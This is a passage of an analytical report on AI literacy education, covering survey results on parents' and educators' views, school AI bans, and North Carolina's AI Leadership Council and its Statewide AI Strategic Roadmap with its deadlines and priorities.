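| AI doesn't belong in K-12 education at this time | 28% | 12% |

Adding the first two rows gives the headline figures of 40% of parents and 59% of educators. Morning Consult's key findings describe these as support for an elective course, but its table shows that they also include people who want AI literacy to be compulsory. Support for an elective alone was 23% among parents and 36% among educators.

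The question also measures support for Boinodiris's approach poorly. She wants AI literacy taught across disciplines, so that pupils might discuss biased data in history or consent in biology. A parent who liked that idea could reasonably choose the third answer, which rules out only a separate class. The fourth answer groups parents who object to chatbots in the classroom with parents who don't want their children to learn about AI at all, and the first group may well be larger.

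The finding that 77% of parents want a say involves a similar confusion. Morning Consult's summary describes this as a say in how schools teach AI, but the statement parents agreed with was about how AI "is used in their child's classroom". Almost as many educators (75%) agreed. Only 20% of parents said they clearly understood the guidance their child receives on AI. A parent who asks whether a chatbot marks her son's homework is already asking one of Boinodiris's questions, and the school could answer it without changing its lessons.

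### Learning about AI without using it

The difference between learning about AI and learning with it began to matter in practice in September 2026, when the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City announced a ban for elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

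Schools can still teach the subject where AI use is restricted. Most of the MIT Media Lab's activities can be done on paper, as can an ethical matrix. Pupils could also guess the next word of a sentence and compare their guesses, taking the part of a language model as the adults did in the experiment by Fan and colleagues.

Auditing a generative system is harder to reconcile with a ban. If the rules allow it, a teacher could enter the prompts and hand out printed results for the class to count. Pupils could not then follow up a surprising answer with a prompt of their own, and learning to test a hunch is much of the point of the exercise. They could still audit other kinds of AI, such as a video site's recommendation system. The Alliance's hackathon, which had students build projects with generative AI, would be much harder to run under such rules.

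There is a reasonable case for the restrictions. In the IBM survey, classroom teachers worried most that students would depend on AI (52%) and use it to cheat or plagiarise (47%), and a lesson on data provenance does little to address either concern. But school rules don't apply to the phone a pupil uses at home. A 12-year-old in New York who asks a chatbot for advice needs to know that it can be wrong. Teachers may be less likely to explain this if the school treats a ban on using AI as a reason not to discuss it.

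## A state literacy plan: North Carolina's AI Leadership Council

North Carolina plans to offer AI training in every part of the state, and Boinodiris voted for the plan. The plan began on 2 September 2025, when Governor Josh Stein signed Executive Order 24, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence That Benefits All North Carolinians* (2025). The order created an AI Leadership Council to advise the governor and state agencies, with the aim of making North Carolina a national leader in AI literacy, governance and use.

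The council had to recommend a literacy strategy to improve "public understanding, skill development, and effective utilization of AI". A new AI Accelerator, part of the state's Department of Information Technology (NCDIT), would then work with other agencies to develop training for the general public. The order's suggested topics were basic AI concepts, fraud and misinformation, ethics and safety. The council can only advise, and it will close at the end of 2028 unless the governor extends it.

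In *Governor Stein Announces Executive Order on AI* (2025), the governor's office named Boinodiris, of IBM Consulting, as one of the council's first members. NCDIT's *AI Leadership Council Members* lists others from state agencies, universities, local government, the legislature, a trade union federation and companies such as Bank of America. The council is much like the cross-sector state centres she had praised to Nevala five months earlier.

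### What the minutes record about Boinodiris

The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that Michael Martine represented Boinodiris at the first meeting, in November 2025. Teena Piccione, then the state's technology secretary and a co-chair, told members she wanted North Carolina to become the most AI-literate state. In group discussions, members broadly agreed that training for state employees should go beyond basic literacy to "true fluency".

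Boinodiris attended the January and April meetings, both held online. The council divided its work among four subcommittees: talent and workforce, governance and safety, government innovation, and infrastructure. The *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for January and April do not list the subcommittees' members or attribute any remarks to her. The subcommittees met eight more times between March and May, but NCDIT's *AI Leadership Council* page has no materials from those meetings.

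Boinodiris's influence on the plan can't be measured. Two phrases in the April minutes resemble hers, but either could have come from someone else. The governance subcommittee wanted to define "functional and non-functional requirements", which are the last two steps of her workshop, but software engineers commonly use that phrase. The innovation discussion mentioned "multidisciplinary AI literacy efforts", which several of the council's academics could have suggested.

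On 9 June 2026 the council adopted its Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap by 16 votes to 1, according to that day's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Boinodiris voted in favour. Hannah Drummond, a nurse and vice president of the state's trade union federation, cast the only vote against, and the minutes do not include her reason.

Three of the council's four legislators were absent. Two of them, Senator Todd Johnson and Representative Jake Johnson, hold leadership posts in the majority and missed all four full meetings. Their absence could matter because the co-chairs called the legislature's support crucial. The co-chairs expect most of the recommendations to need money from existing budgets or new sources.

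### What the council recommends

The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap* has 17 goals and 25 recommendations, each with an owner and a completion date. It starts from seven principles:

1. Attract companies and investors committed to responsible AI
2. Make all residents AI-literate
3. Prepare workers so that AI assists them instead of replacing them
4. Make AI systems understandable and accountable, so that people can challenge their results
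5. Protect essential services from AI-related failures and weaknesses
6. Give people control over their personal information
7. Keep AI accurate and unbiased, and protect people's freedom to make their own choices

The second principle is that all residents should be able to "understand, use, and critically evaluate" AI. Boinodiris and Digital Promise both define AI literacy with these verbs, so the wording is not evidence that she wrote the principle.

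The recommendations most relevant to literacy and accountability are due on these dates:

| Due | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| September 2026 | Minimum standards for the AI that state agencies use |
| December 2026 | Public reporting of high-risk government AI, with a way for residents to give feedback |
| March 2027 | Limits on the use of AI in decisions about government benefits |
| March 2027 | AI policies, guidelines and staff training plans in public schools |
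| March 2027 | AI training for state employees |
| December 2027 | An AI liaison in each cabinet agency |
| June 2028 | Free basic AI training in all 100 counties |
| September 2028 | AI micro-credentials, which are short qualifications in particular skills |

The county training comes closest to Boinodiris's wish for museums and libraries to teach the public about AI. The council wants public libraries, community colleges, community centres and the state's career centres to deliver the training, in person and online. It mentions museums only as places other communities have used. Libraries are not listed as owners, so they may have to teach a course that other bodies design and fund.

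Residents would learn about AI concepts, everyday digital tools, online safety, scams and responsible use. A course on these topics could easily leave out Boinodiris's questions about consent, the origin of data and who is accountable for a system. The council also set no number of residents to train and no test of what they learn, so one poorly attended class in each county might meet the target.

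### Teaching AI without more screens

At the June meeting, members asked how schools could teach AI without adding screens or completely changing the curriculum. The member from the Department of Public Instruction, which oversees the state's public schools, pointed to the department's existing guidance on building AI skills into current lessons. The council then agreed to change the plan's wording slightly to focus on "developmentally appropriate" teaching.

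This phrase has a fairly definite meaning in North Carolina. Vera Cubero, who represents the department on the council, explained its guidance to a separate advisory council on student safety in March. According to EdNC's *As more students use AI, governor's advisory council discusses responsible integration*, children from pre-kindergarten to fifth grade should not interact with AI in their learning at all, and should instead develop the critical thinking they will need for AI literacy later.

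The new wording limits screens less for older pupils. The published roadmap recommends developmentally appropriate "AI-enabled learning experiences" and access to approved AI tools suited to each age group. It also calls for teachers to discuss AI within existing lessons in all subjects. Boinodiris similarly wants AI taught across disciplines.

Training teachers may be harder than agreeing on the wording. Cubero thought teachers would need at least 10 hours of training to begin with, but said North Carolina was losing the school staff who usually provide it. By March 2027, the state is supposed to have encouraged every district and charter school to adopt a policy, guidelines and a training plan, but the deadline does not require anyone to have completed those 10 hours.

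Legislators have taken a different approach with House Bill 301, which would add AI literacy to the computer science that pupils must study, starting in the 2028–29 school year, as Taylor and Denning (2026) reported in *Putting guardrails on AI in education. Bipartisan support for NC legislation*. The state Senate backed the bill unanimously in June, but it had not become law when they wrote. It would also train teachers and administrators. Boinodiris would probably welcome the training but dislike the choice of subject, since she doesn't want AI literacy confined to computer science. North Carolina's definition of computer science does include its impact on society, so a good teacher could include her questions.

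### Where the plan leans towards job skills

Three of the five recommendations in the roadmap's "Prepare" category, which covers education and training, are mainly about employment. One would have ten employers help define the skills that graduates need for entry-level jobs. Another would create apprenticeships and other routes into state government, and the third would establish the micro-credentials. The council aims for more than 50,000 residents to earn credentials in "employment-enabling AI skills". Even in schools, it wants the expectations of employers and colleges to guide which skills pupils learn.

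The state promoted the plan in similar terms. NCDIT's *Governor Stein Announces AI Strategic Roadmap* (2026) linked preparing residents to keeping North Carolina's status as "the Top State for Business". The following month, Lee Lilley, the commerce secretary and a co-chair of the council, said the state needed to capitalise on the AI boom, as Laissle (2026) reported in *NC commerce secretary says state needs to capitalize on AI boom*.

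The emphasis on jobs is understandable, because people worried about losing their work may sign up for a qualification even if they would never attend a library talk on data provenance. The micro-credentials would also cover ethics, privacy and auditing, and Boinodiris considers auditing essential for staff who govern AI. Tracy Schmeltzer, a dean at Wayne Community College, told EdNC that her college teaches AI literacy across disciplines so that graduates in fields such as health care can evaluate and govern AI as well as apply it (*New strategic roadmap from governor's AI Leadership Council calls for more partnerships*, 2026).

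The risk is that employers will help design the credentials, and what they want workers to know differs from what citizens need to know. A company may pay for staff who can use an AI agent, but it has less reason to teach applicants to ask how its hiring software rejected them. At the April meeting, some council members did raise the danger of AI excluding qualified candidates. Boinodiris warned against treating literacy as a technical skill. Measuring a plan's success by how well people use the tools would make that mistake, even if the plan taught no programming.

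### Governance before public training

The council's deadlines, which Boinodiris voted for, are modest evidence against her claim that nothing else in AI ethics can be accomplished without an AI-literate world. The council wanted standards for state agencies 21 months before basic training reaches every county, and public reporting of high-risk systems 18 months before. That schedule would make little sense if public literacy had to come first.

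Her vote does not mean she liked every date. In June the council agreed that education and training should happen faster, but none of the published deadlines in that category falls before March 2027. The order may simply reflect how long each job takes, since writing standards for agencies is quicker than teaching millions of people. The deadlines are also completion dates, and the county training will arrive in phases, so some residents could take it well before 2028. The schedule therefore suggests that governance and literacy can proceed together. But it is only a plan, and agencies could find they can't apply the standards until their staff know more.

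The measures differ in how much the public must know for them to work. The proposed rule on benefits would bar AI from making the final decision on whether someone qualifies, which would protect even a claimant who has never heard of machine learning. The same recommendation would let residents opt out of some uses of their data, but like the airport opt-out that Nevala described, this helps only those who know they can. Another measure would label official messages so that residents can check they are genuine. The council plans to teach people to recognise these messages through the county training, and it is right to do so, because a label protects only people who know what it means.

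Officials need to know more about AI than the public does. The proposed AI liaisons closely resemble the accountable person Boinodiris described to Nevala. They would spend at least half their time on AI, keep an inventory of their agency's systems, uphold whistleblower protections and have the authority to enforce the standards. Training for state employees is due nine months before the liaisons are, which fits her view that literacy comes first. But the standards are due before either. Until the liaisons start, committees whose members have other jobs will handle oversight.

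The liaisons will need more than a title. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) covers a report by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, which found that many state AI leaders lack staff, funding and authority. The finding is about states in general, but Boinodiris warned of the same weakness when she said the job needs power and a funded mandate.

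The schedule is also limited evidence because its earliest measures cover the state's own use of AI, which a governor can largely control without public pressure. The council wants a package of laws in 2027 to protect residents from harm by private companies, but legislators may ignore it unless voters care. Boinodiris's argument is stronger for these laws, though the Senate's unanimous vote on House Bill 301 suggests that politicians will sometimes act before the public has had any training.

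### Progress since July and future evidence

Little public news of the plan has appeared since its release in July 2026. It is unclear whether the state met the plan's first deadline, for the standards in September. In October, Archer (2026) reported in *Playlab launches inaugural cohort in NC* that school districts had joined a programme in which educators and students design their own AI tools. There is no sign that the council was involved. The council plans to publish a second roadmap with an update on progress in June 2027.

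The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill's Local Libraries and Generative AI project should provide better evidence on libraries. It runs from summer 2026 to 2028, according to GovTech's *UNC to Partner With Public Libraries for Statewide AI Study*. Researchers will work with one group of public libraries, then refine their approach with a second. They will study each library's technology, whether its staff have the capacity to help, and what the community thinks of AI. The results could show whether libraries can do the job Boinodiris and the council want them to do. The first group's results may be more useful to the state, because the second group's could arrive too late to shape the county training.

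The project is less likely to show whether training leads residents to hold anyone to account. The state could test this by training counties in random order and comparing how often their residents use the new feedback system to question a government AI tool. If residents of the counties trained first submit more well-founded complaints, and agencies change their systems as a result, Boinodiris would have the evidence her argument currently lacks.
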